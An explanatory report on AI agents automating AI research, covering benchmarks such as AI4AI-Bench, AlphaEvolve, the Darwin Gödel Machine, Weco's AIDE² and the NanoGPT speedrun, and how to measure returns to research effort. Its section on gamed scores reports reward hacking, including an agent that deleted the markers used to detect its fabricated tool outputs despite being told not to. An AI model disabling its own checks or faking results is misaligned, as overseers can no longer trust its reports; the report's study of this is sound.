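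The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on how fast capabilities are advancing, so a test of one model can't show whether a company has crossed it.

### Better settings or a better learning algorithm?

A model can improve a training program without improving the way the trained model learns. It might run the program for longer or choose a better size for each training step. Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench to distinguish such changes from changes to the learning algorithm.

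They consider the algorithm the most likely source of compounding progress. Kernel improvements stop when the code reaches the chip's limits, and the supply of human text limits improvements in data. A better algorithm makes every later training run more efficient, including the one that produces the next agent. Their ranking is disputable, since better data may explain much of the recent progress in language models.

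AI4AI-Bench contains ten research projects, each with working code for a different family of algorithms. An agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip to improve the code, and it can check its ideas against a quick, rough measure of quality any number of times. The researchers then keep only the code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with a test that the agent could not run. They run and score the original code the same way.

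The results use different units, so Chi and colleagues convert them to a common scale. A model with no useful information scores 0, the original code scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. Above 0.1, the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance to a perfect result that the agent closed)

One project is to prune a language model, which means removing some of its parameters to make it smaller. The original code produced a model with a perplexity of 53.4, and one agent reduced this to 16.2. The natural logarithms of these perplexities are 3.98 and 2.79, and a perfect model would have a log-perplexity of 0. The agent therefore closed 1.19/3.98, or 30 per cent, of the distance to a perfect model, for a score of 0.37.

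Six models were tested at different levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations. Their average score was 0.166, or about 7 per cent of the way from the original code to a perfect result. Claude Opus 5 did best with an average of 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with 0.174. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent made the project's result worse.

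These scores are low partly because the scale extends to results that no model can reach. For instance, no language model can reach a perplexity of 1, because loss has a floor. Chi and colleagues had no human experts attempt the tasks, so the scores don't show how the agents compare with people. Many of the 124 failures were very slight and could be random variation, since each configuration tried each project only once.

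The results for individual projects are more informative than the averages:

| Project | Measure | Original code | Best of 29 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to solve puzzles by trial and error | Puzzles solved | 17% | 100% |
| Pruning a language model | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 |
| Training a model on preferences between answers | Instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% |
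| Averaging the parameters of 72 image models | Accuracy | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| Training a small model with a teacher's feedback | Competition maths problems solved | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| Fine-tuning a model to write code | Programming problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% |

Agents solved the puzzle project by turning it into an imitation problem. They generated many puzzle boards, worked out the best move at each step, and trained the model to copy those moves. This works well when a program can find the best move, but it doesn't make trial-and-error learning more efficient on problems with no known solution. Without the puzzle project, Opus 5's average falls from 0.25 to about 0.20.

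A separate language model classified what the agents changed. Of 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 changed only how the program ran, such as its settings or the length of the run. The other 122 changed how the model learned, including the measure of error minimized in training, the rule for updating the model's parameters, or its training data. These 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Without the puzzle project, the gap narrows to 0.182 versus 0.128. Stronger models changed the learning procedure more often, so some of the gap probably reflects their general ability.

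As reasoning effort rose from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure rose from 8 to 64 per cent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that more effort helps mainly because it leads agents to attempt these deeper changes.

The intermediate settings fit that explanation less well. From the third-highest setting to the second-highest, the share of deeper changes rose from 49 to 65 per cent, but the average score fell from 0.195 to 0.163. Part of the overall gain came from agents producing a usable model more often. Of the 19 attempts that scored zero because they produced none, 12 were at the two lowest settings.

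The same data give a rough curve of score against effort, like the ones from RE-Bench. Across the three GPT-5.6 models, going from the lowest effort setting to the highest raised the typical cost of an attempt about 20-fold, from $1.69 to $34.60, and the average score roughly doubled. Opus 5, the best model in the test, got its highest score at medium effort. Its lower scores at higher settings could be due to random variation, since there were so few attempts, but the results don't show that effort beyond medium helps it.

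### Ideas, execution, debugging and judgement

Models are strongest when someone has already defined the task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from its own research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. These figures come from everyday use, where researchers choose what to give an agent, so the percentages also depend on how well researchers know its limits.

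Debugging can go very well when an error is visible in the results. In the pruning project of AI4AI-Bench, one agent's first attempt produced an extremely bad perplexity of 572. The agent traced this to a step that overwrote the first layer's input, so the pruning code was reading data from the last layer instead. In the project that averages image models, another agent built a tool that cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38, which let it compare several methods within its four hours.

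Models have more trouble finding a promising direction. AI4AI-Bench explicitly instructed agents to improve the training algorithm, but more than half changed only how it ran. Chi and colleagues also cite results from autoresearch, a setup in which an agent can freely edit a short training program. The agent's edits resembled a search through possible settings, and conventional search programs did better.

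More elaborate search doesn't necessarily improve an agent's results. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks. A simple agent that always builds on its best result so far did nearly as well as the top agent, which explores a tree of possible solutions. Agents that settled on a direction early tended to finish with better results, while trying a wider variety of solutions had no clear benefit.

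The simple approach tended to work better when there were many improvements to find, and broader searches tended to work better when there were few. A test with many easy improvements may therefore favour persistence over the broader search that researchers need once they have made the easy discoveries.

Models are still weak at judging results. An AI4AI-Bench agent could always submit the original code and score about 0.1, so any agent that scored well below that made a poor decision about what to keep. METR's staff found no useful designs among the evaluations that models proposed. At OpenAI, people still make these decisions.

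These weaknesses matter for the loop because someone has to choose among the results. If agents produce ten times as many experiments but people still have to decide which deserve a larger trial, those decisions will limit the pace of improvement.

### Why a high score may not mean faster research

Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can score quickly. AI4AI-Bench allows much longer runs than most tests, but 12 hours on one chip is still tiny compared with the compute used to train a leading model. According to experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the largest historical gains in algorithmic efficiency came from changes whose benefits grew with compute. An agent could do very well in small tests without finding any such change, or it could discard one because the benefit was invisible at small scale.

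Models may also have seen solutions during training, since past Kaggle competitions often have public discussions and winning code. In AI4AI-Bench, agents used "greedy soup", a published way of choosing which models to average, and DAgger, an established method of learning by imitation. Knowing when to apply an old technique is useful in research, but if most of an agent's gains come from known methods, the gains may run out once the agent has applied those methods.

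Another danger is reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without doing what the task was meant to measure. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, which human reviewers then check. Chi and colleagues reduce the risk by running the final test after the agent has stopped work. But in some projects the rough measure available to the agent uses data from the same collection as the final test, so the agent could still overfit to that data.

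Even when an agent passes a test without cheating, its work may not be usable. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real software. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. A company that counted every pass as finished work would overestimate its gain in research effort.

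The gap may be much larger for research inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark time horizons with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used horizons extrapolated from ECI scores, which may account for part of the difference.

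Another part may come from the people who set the human times. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the professionals who attempt them start with little background. An employee who already knows the code might finish the same work much sooner. If a newcomer needs eight hours and an experienced colleague needs two, an agent that completes the task passes an eight-hour test but saves the colleague at most two hours.

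## Systems that rewrite their own tools

Several research groups have used agents to improve the software that AI runs on or trains with. Some agents speed up kernels, others rewrite scaffolds, and a few change a model's parameters. Each system is a small working version of the self-improvement loop, so researchers can test whether one round of improvement makes the next easier.

### Propose, run, score, keep

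In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that such proofs are impossible in practice. Even a tool that seems obviously useful may help one model and confuse another, so current systems rely on trial and error.

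These systems all follow much the same procedure. A language model reads a program, usually along with earlier attempts and their scores, and writes a change. The system runs the changed program and scores the result automatically. If the score is good enough, the system keeps the new version as a starting point for later changes. Otherwise it discards that version. The process repeats until the time or money runs out. It requires a score that a computer can calculate with little compute, which, according to Huxiu, is why self-improvement appeared first in mathematics and code.

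Gains compound only if the improved system is better at making the next improvement, as well as better at its task. Repeating the same procedure isn't enough, because a model could spend a year speeding up kernels without getting better at doing so.

Researchers can test whether a new version of a system is better at making improvements by giving the old and new versions the same budget to improve a third system. Suppose the third system starts with a score of 50. If the old version raises it to 56 and the new one raises it to 59, the new version has made one and a half times as much progress. If both reach 56, the new version is no better at making improvements, whatever its own benchmark scores. The test uses a third system because a new version that worked on itself would start from a higher score, with fewer easy gains left.

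Even if the new version clearly outperformed the old one, that would not prove that progress will keep accelerating on its own, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the system's ability to find them.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) searches for better programs by a process loosely modelled on evolution. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve then picks a program from its database and prompts a Gemini model to edit it, including other successful programs in the prompt as examples to draw on. Most requests go to a fast model that produces many ideas, and some go to a stronger model that produces fewer but better ones.

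The system runs each new program through a series of increasingly difficult tests, so bad ones fail early, before they use much compute. The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, which lets the search return to an approach that seemed less promising at first.

DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. Engineers collected the shapes that came up in real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half for testing. The rule it found for choosing tile sizes made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' version, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The search took days instead of the months engineers had previously needed.

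AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are idle. Using a simulator fed with records of past workloads, AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the available machines. The formula also did well on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google then introduced it across its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for Transformers, by 32 per cent.

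### Why a much faster kernel saves so little

Suppose a training run takes 100 days, and one kernel accounts for 20 of them. If the kernel already runs at 50 per cent of the chip's limit, perfect code would double its speed and cut those 20 days to 10. The whole run would then take 90 days, so improving this kernel can shorten the run by at most a tenth.

The ceiling appears even lower in the Gemini example. If making a kernel 23 per cent faster reduces training time by 1 per cent, the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of that time, and reducing its running time to zero would save no more than that. Further gains have to come from other parts of the training program, which is one reason to expect progress in spurts rather than steady acceleration.

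AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving in Gemini's training time was small compared with the usual pace of progress. Algorithmic efficiency has historically grown about threefold a year, which is equivalent to saving 1 per cent roughly twice a week. It would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent to halve the training time.

A better Gemini would probably make AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements, since Novikov and colleagues found that the search did worse when it used only a small model. But a 1 per cent saving hardly improves Gemini, and they did not test whether successive versions of AlphaEvolve found improvements faster. AlphaEvolve does improve its own prompts during a search. The model suggests new instructions for them, and AlphaEvolve evolves these alongside the programs. When the researchers switched this off, the search for faster ways to multiply matrices made less progress.

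Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. This gain was far bigger than Gemini's, perhaps because fewer specialists had already optimised Klarna's code. These results show that AlphaEvolve is useful for a growing range of tasks, but they don't show that its gains compound.

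Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built the much simpler autoresearch setup. According to Fortune (2026), its agent ran 700 experiments over two days on the training of a small language model and found 20 improvements. These also sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent, which is encouraging, though that model was still small. The agent itself stayed the same, so the experiment can't show whether it would have done better after improving itself.

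### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues, a coding agent edits its own code. The system starts with a simple agent consisting of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the rest of the agent is ordinary code, so improving the agent is itself a coding task.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. A model examines the logs of a task that the agent failed and suggests a new feature. The agent then adds the feature to its own code. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. The most promising agents attempt 200 tasks in total. Every agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

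After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20 per cent for the original. The best open-source agent that people had designed around the same model solved 51 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The changes resemble what a human engineer might have tried. The original editing tool could only overwrite whole files, so the agent added a way to replace one piece of text. It also learned to try again if its first attempt changed only the tests, and to produce several solutions and have a model choose the best.

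Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with self-editing switched off, so that the original agent made every change and its descendants only took the tests. They also tried two simpler ways of choosing which agent to edit. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of tasks, so they are higher than those for the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
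| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| System always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench with the fixed editor, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is some of the best public evidence that an improved agent can be better at making further improvements. About 51 per cent of the agents the full system produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent for the fixed editor.

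However, a SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, while a run with the fixed editor cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got consistent results, but they don't report repeated runs with the fixed editor. The experiment also compares the original agent with all its successors together, so it can't show whether later generations kept getting better at editing or whether a few early changes, such as the new editing tool, provided most of the benefit.

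The improvements did not always transfer to other models. When the researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, it scored 59.5 per cent, up from 19 per cent in the original agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. The researchers count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but a gain of 1.2 points is weak support. If a scaffold has to evolve again for each new model, some of the gains will be lost each time the model changes.

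A follow-up, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between a coding agent's benchmark score and how much its later modifications could improve it. The researchers therefore judge an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. If ability at a task is a poor guide to ability at self-improvement, rising benchmark scores are weak evidence that the gains compound.

### Eight days of AIDE²

AIDE², from the startup Weco AI, applies the procedure to a machine learning research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent tries to improve the code for a given task. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code to make it better at such tasks.

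The tasks cover training machine learning models, solving difficult optimisation problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The research agent has a fixed amount of money for each task, which pays for both the model and the experiments, so it can't improve its score simply by spending more. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer loop keeps or rejects a rewrite based on a private score, computed on data that the research agent never sees.

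The outer agent was the best research agent Weco's engineers had built after two years of work, and it used Claude Opus 4.7. The agent it rewrote started as a stripped-down version of an earlier design and used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Over eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The rewritten agent's average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of the agent Weco's engineers had built.

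The original research agent always worked on its best solution so far. The final agent switches between five strategies, from cautious edits to complete rewrites, and every five steps it tries a new strategy on the best solution. It also no longer sends the model the full history of its work with every request, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on some benchmarks and left money for more attempts.

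Not every change was useful. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but Weco found that it had never affected a choice. The company says it doesn't know which parts of the final agent matter.

Since the outer loop chose rewrites by their private scores, some of the gain could have been luck or overfitting. Weco therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that the search hadn't used. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather forecasting task unlike anything in the original set. However, an earlier version, from step 47, beat the final one on two of the four, even though the later rewrites had raised the score used for selection.

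The seven improvements came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Two came in the first six steps, and the other five took 79 more. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites. This looks like ordinary diminishing returns, as one would expect, because the same outer agent made every improvement and the research agent never took over that job, even as it got better.

### The ignition test

Weco then ran a version of the experiment described above, which it calls the ignition test. It put the research agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent that had discovered it. Each agent had 50 steps to improve a copy of the step-47 agent, and Weco ran each three times.

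The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The step-47 agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent needed about 40. If that difference is real, the step-47 agent makes improvements roughly twice as fast. But the results varied so much between runs that Weco calls the test inconclusive.

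The original eight-day run had also ended at 0.778. Perhaps scaffold changes can't raise Gemini 3 Flash much above 0.78 on these tasks. In that case, even a much better improver would finish with the same score, and the only visible difference would be how quickly it got there. A test with harder tasks that left more room for improvement would be more informative but would cost more.

According to Huxiu, Weco classifies self-improvement into four levels. At level 0, the loop works but human engineers are faster. At level 1, the loop is better value than human research. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements, and level 3 requires progress to accelerate on a constant budget. Weco claims to have reached only level 1. Huxiu's introduction to the subject, published in September 2026, did not find sufficient public evidence of a system whose improvements make it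 better at improving itself.

### Models that change their own parameters

All of these agents depend on a model that stays the same, which limits how much a better scaffold can improve them. A model that could improve its own parameters would not have this limit.

Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports on a 2026 study called Self-Rewriting, in which models edited their parameters directly. A 27-billion-parameter model improved by 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, and kept improving for eight rounds. It also repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image benchmark from 7 to 70 per cent. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. The eight rounds of gains are promising, but they don't show that the model got better at editing its parameters, because applying the same skill eight times could give the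 same result.

An earlier system, SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes closer to improving its own method of improvement. Given new information, the model writes its own training examples and can choose settings such as the number of passes through them. The system then trains the model on those examples, tests it, and rewards the ways of writing them that worked best. According to Huxiu, two rounds raised the model's accuracy on questions about new material from 32.7 to 47.0 per cent. But judging each set of examples requires training and testing the model again, and repeated changes can make it lose what it learned earlier.

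Gains from self-training can also reverse. In R-Zero, one copy of a model invents problems at the edge of what another copy can solve, and the second copy learns from them. The second copy's mathematics scores rose by about 6.5 points, but after several rounds the answers it was learning from became less reliable and its performance fell.

### How agents gamed their scores

A system that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep any trick that raises the score. This happened in EURISKO, one of the first self-improving programs, which Douglas Lenat built in 1981. The program created rules for solving problems and rated them by their discoveries. According to Huxiu, one rule got a nearly perfect rating by adding its own name to the discoveries of other rules.

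The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar when Zhang and colleagues asked it to fix a problem with its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model sometimes wrote that a test had passed when it had not run one. To detect this, the researchers inserted markers whenever the model used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had made up the tool's output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that inserted the markers, although its instructions prohibited changing them. The model was still making up results, but the test could no longer detect it.

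The agent couldn't see the code that calculated the score, and the researchers found that such gaming was more common when it could. Hiding the code therefore helped but didn't solve the problem, because the agent still controlled the records that the code relied on. A safer design would also keep those records out of the agent's reach.

In the main experiment, the model that suggested new features could see SWE-bench's private tests for the tasks that an agent had failed, so it could have suggested features that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code by hand and found no sign of this. The agents also improved on other benchmarks, which suggests that they learned more than the answers.

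Weco measured reward hacking on kernel tasks, which were not used to choose rewrites. Agents saw how fast a kernel ran on its own, and the researchers then checked whether the speed-up survived inside a real training program. The original agent's kernels failed this check in a way that counted as reward hacking in 55 per cent of 38 cases. The rate fell to 32 per cent for the final agent and was 39 per cent for the human-built one.

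Private scores may have helped here, since they favour agents whose solutions work on unseen data. The final agent also includes a reminder in every coding request to its model that a hidden test will decide the result. But Weco didn't establish which changes reduced the gaming, and the final agent and the human-built one differ by only three cases out of 38. Nearly a third of the final agent's results were still misleading.

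The agent also found a scoring program that crashed on every test case if a single one failed, and repaired it. The repair was harmless, but an agent that can fix its own scoring program may also be able to change the program to inflate its score.

Another approach is to restrict the changes a system can make. AlphaEvolve could choose the tile sizes for Gemini's kernel but not alter the arithmetic, so it couldn't make the kernel faster by making its results wrong. For FlashAttention, where it could change more, human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs. Huxiu describes a system called RRSI that limits the number of changes in each proposal and uses a critic to flag those that seem designed for a particular benchmark. RRSI scored up to 4.3 percentage points higher on unseen benchmarks than the same kind of search without these restrictions.

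### What it costs to check an improvement

Testing a change takes far more resources than writing it. At Weco, testing the research agents cost far more than proposing the rewrites, so the company used a more capable model for the proposals. Testing a single AlphaEvolve candidate can reasonably take around 100 hours of computing time.

Testing also appears to account for most of the cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Of the 80 agents in a run, about 41 passed the first stage and attempted all 60 tasks, while the rest stopped after ten. By this rough calculation, the tests cost at least $16,600, or three quarters of the $22,000 total. According to Huxiu, a study called RSI Tax found that verification took up between 75 and 94 per cent of costs.

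This limits how much a system gains from proposing changes more cheaply. If tests take up 80 per cent of the budget and proposals become free, the same money pays for only 1.25 times as many attempts. Better proposals would help much more. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites to find seven worth keeping, so an agent that proposed only those seven could have made the same progress with about a fourteenth of the tests.

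A system could also run fewer tests. ELITE, another system in Huxiu's survey, has several agents try different improvements, then reads their code and combines the compatible parts without first scoring each agent on tasks. It raised an agent's score on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent but took about nine times as long. ELITE still checks that its code runs, and people need a conventional benchmark to know whether the final agent is better.

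Small improvements are expensive to verify. Suppose one agent solves 50 per cent of tasks and another solves 60 per cent. Each needs to attempt about 200 tasks before the difference is twice its standard error. If the second agent solves only 51 per cent, each needs about 20,000. At the SWE-bench price of nearly $6 a task, the cost per agent rises from about $1,200 to $117,000. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces these numbers, but an improvement a tenth as large still takes about a hundred times as many tests to detect, so checking gets much more expensive as the large gains run out.

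## Measuring improvement against research effort directly

The AIDE² log, which records seven useful rewrites in 99 attempts, gives a crude curve of progress against research effort. To turn such a log into a scaling law, researchers would need to measure effort in hours or dollars, including failed ideas and experiments, and progress as the time or compute needed for a fixed training task.

### What the law would have to specify

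The simplest version would be a power law:

A = A₀ · (E/E₀)^r

A is algorithmic efficiency at a fixed scale of training, E is the total research effort so far, and A₀ and E₀ are their starting values. The exponent r is the return to research, which Forethought defines as the number of times efficiency doubles each time total effort doubles.

A usable law would also include the range of effort that the data cover, because an exponent fitted to data from 100 to 1,000 hours of work is weak evidence about what a million hours would achieve.

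People and AI agents need separate curves of improvement against effort because agents have tended to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Companies mostly use the two together, so they also need a curve for people working with agents. METR (2026) expects this third curve to lie above the other two if people use AI sensibly, though it cites an experiment in which AI help made people slower. It recommends measuring effort in dollars, so that wages, AI usage and experiments all count.

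Even three good curves would not be enough if they all came from small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency has grown about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. Over five years, the same research effort would produce a gain of about 8-fold at small scale and 98-fold at the larger scale. The full law would therefore need a separate curve for each size of training run, and researchers would have to test the same series of methods at several sizes to draw them.

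### The NanoGPT speedrun

The closest public data come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text the model has not seen. They can change the architecture, the optimiser and most of the code. The contest began in May 2024 with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that took 45 minutes to train.

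By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) used Claude Code to classify each record by how deep the idea was and where it came from:

| Type of record | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| **By depth** | | |
| Shallow or moderate | Switching to a newly released software library | About 21 times |
| Deep or breakthrough | A new optimiser, Muon | About 1.5 times |
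| **By source** | | |
| Imported from a paper or library | A faster published attention kernel | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work | A connection pattern first used in image networks | 3.0 times |
| Invented for the speedrun | A new way of pairing attention heads | 1.6 times |

Most of the speed-up came from ideas that other people had already developed. Only one of the first 20 records came from a new idea, the Muon optimizer, compared with a third of the later ones. Muon also shows that an idea developed on a tiny model can work at scale, since the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it.

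The size of the gain depends on the unit used to measure it. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 comes from an analysis of training time on fixed hardware, while a second analysis that METR cites found that the cost has fallen only about 75-fold. The gain in arithmetic operations is 1.6 to 1.7 times a year in both analyses, which compounds to roughly 30-fold over seven years. A scaling law for training time would therefore have a much larger exponent than one for operations.

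Four of the 77 records credit both an AI system and a person. Hiverge, Locus and Aster made the code run more efficiently. *Aster* (2026) reports that its agent cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations, a gain of 1.6 per cent, and puts the gains from Locus and Hiverge at 0.9 and 1.3 per cent. The fourth, Station, changed the training schedule and found that one setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months. By August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted five such contributions.

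METR rated all four of the earlier AI ideas as shallow or moderate, but most of the recent human ideas were no deeper. There are too few examples to tell whether agents have shallower ideas than people. The published history also leaves out failed attempts, and the teams did not disclose how much computing power their agents used.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the contest into 19 tasks. In each, an agent tries to reproduce the next human record and is scored on the fraction of the human speed-up it recovers. Some agents get no hint, while others get pseudocode, a description or a short paper explaining the idea. If a model does well only with hints, its weakness is probably in finding ideas rather than in programming. The researchers made 6,840 runs with four older models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models would be harder to test this way because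 their training data may include the answers.

### From record numbers to hours of work

One forum commenter plotted the speedrun's training time against the record number on logarithmic scales. The slope was about −0.80 up to roughly record 12 and about −0.53 after it. Doubling the number of records cuts the training time to 57 per cent of its earlier value at the first slope and to 69 per cent at the second.

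Record number does not measure research effort, although this fit resembles the desired law. One record might take ten minutes and another a week, and the count leaves out failed attempts. The fit is also hard to distinguish from a constant percentage gain per record, which is roughly what METR found on average since record 19, in January 2025. Between records 19 and 82, the time fell by 57 per cent, close to the 54 per cent that a slope of −0.53 predicts. But the next halving would take about 52 more records at a steady percentage gain, and about 220 with the commenter's slope.

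To estimate the effort behind the records, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records with a combined gain of 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours per percentage point. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also used a language model to estimate the work behind every record from the record's code and discussion, then scaled the estimates up to match the interviews. The total was about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour.

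The first $50,000 or so brought the record down to about three minutes, at roughly $200 per 1 per cent gain. After that, each 1 per cent gain cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work. The cost rose mostly because cheap imported ideas ran out. According to the language model's estimates, an invention takes about eight times as much work per 1 per cent gain as an imported idea.

METR found no clear rise in the research effort needed for a given improvement as the time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, that would put β close to zero, meaning that improvements were not getting harder to find. If β were zero, any positive feedback from better models to research effort would accelerate progress. METR doubts that the effort needed would stay stable over a wider range. The contest also drew on new ideas from the rest of the field, and its figures exclude the effort spent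 developing them.

That missing effort makes the exponent almost impossible to determine. Between record 19 and record 82, the contestants' total effort rose about fivefold and speed rose 2.3-fold, which gives an r of about 0.5. If the count also included, say, 10,000 hours of earlier research by others, total effort would have risen by only 13 per cent and r would be about 7. One contributor reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion, which would add almost a third to METR's total.

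### What $10,000 of agent work achieved

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had five days and 32 H100 chips. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same gain. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when retested. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent. At METR's estimated price, people would achieve a gain of about 4 per cent with $10,000.

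The horizons depend heavily on how much it costs people to achieve a 1 per cent gain. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. The order of the two best models hardly changes, so the method is better for comparing models than for estimating how much work they could replace.

METR explains the results with a model of apple picking in which people can reach the whole tree, while agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower branches. In this model, a second run by the same agent adds little because the first has already picked the apples within the agent's reach. Earlier work by a different agent would have the same effect, and record 78 already included some AI improvements. The best agents mostly tuned settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, because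 some changes relied on quirks of this target.

Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs, partly because METR's scaffold gave them constant access to far more chips than they needed. The figures for humans leave out computing costs, but the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This suggests that a shortage of chips is not much of an obstacle to research that uses very small training runs, though companies also have to test their ideas in large ones.

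### Experiments that would give better curves

The most direct experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposed randomising compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues proposed randomising both compute and labour. The simplest design has four groups of teams. One group has standard teams, one has twice the staff per team, one has twice the chips, and one has twice both. With ten teams in each group, and two people on a standard team, the experiment would require 120 researchers. At $300,000 a year each, three months would cost $9 million in wages alone.

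Doubling the staff would also reveal little about whether labour can replace experiments. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour raises research effort 1.33-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it is 2. Differences between teams could easily hide such a small gap. The gap would be obvious with a hundred times the labour, but no company can hire that many researchers for an experiment.

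Agents make such a test possible, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using them as a cheaper substitute for people. A laboratory could run agents ten times at each of four budgets, $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 per run, and vary the share spent on experiments. The test would cost about $1.1 million, nine tenths of it for the $100,000 runs. It would measure how far AI labour can replace compute, but the result might differ for people.

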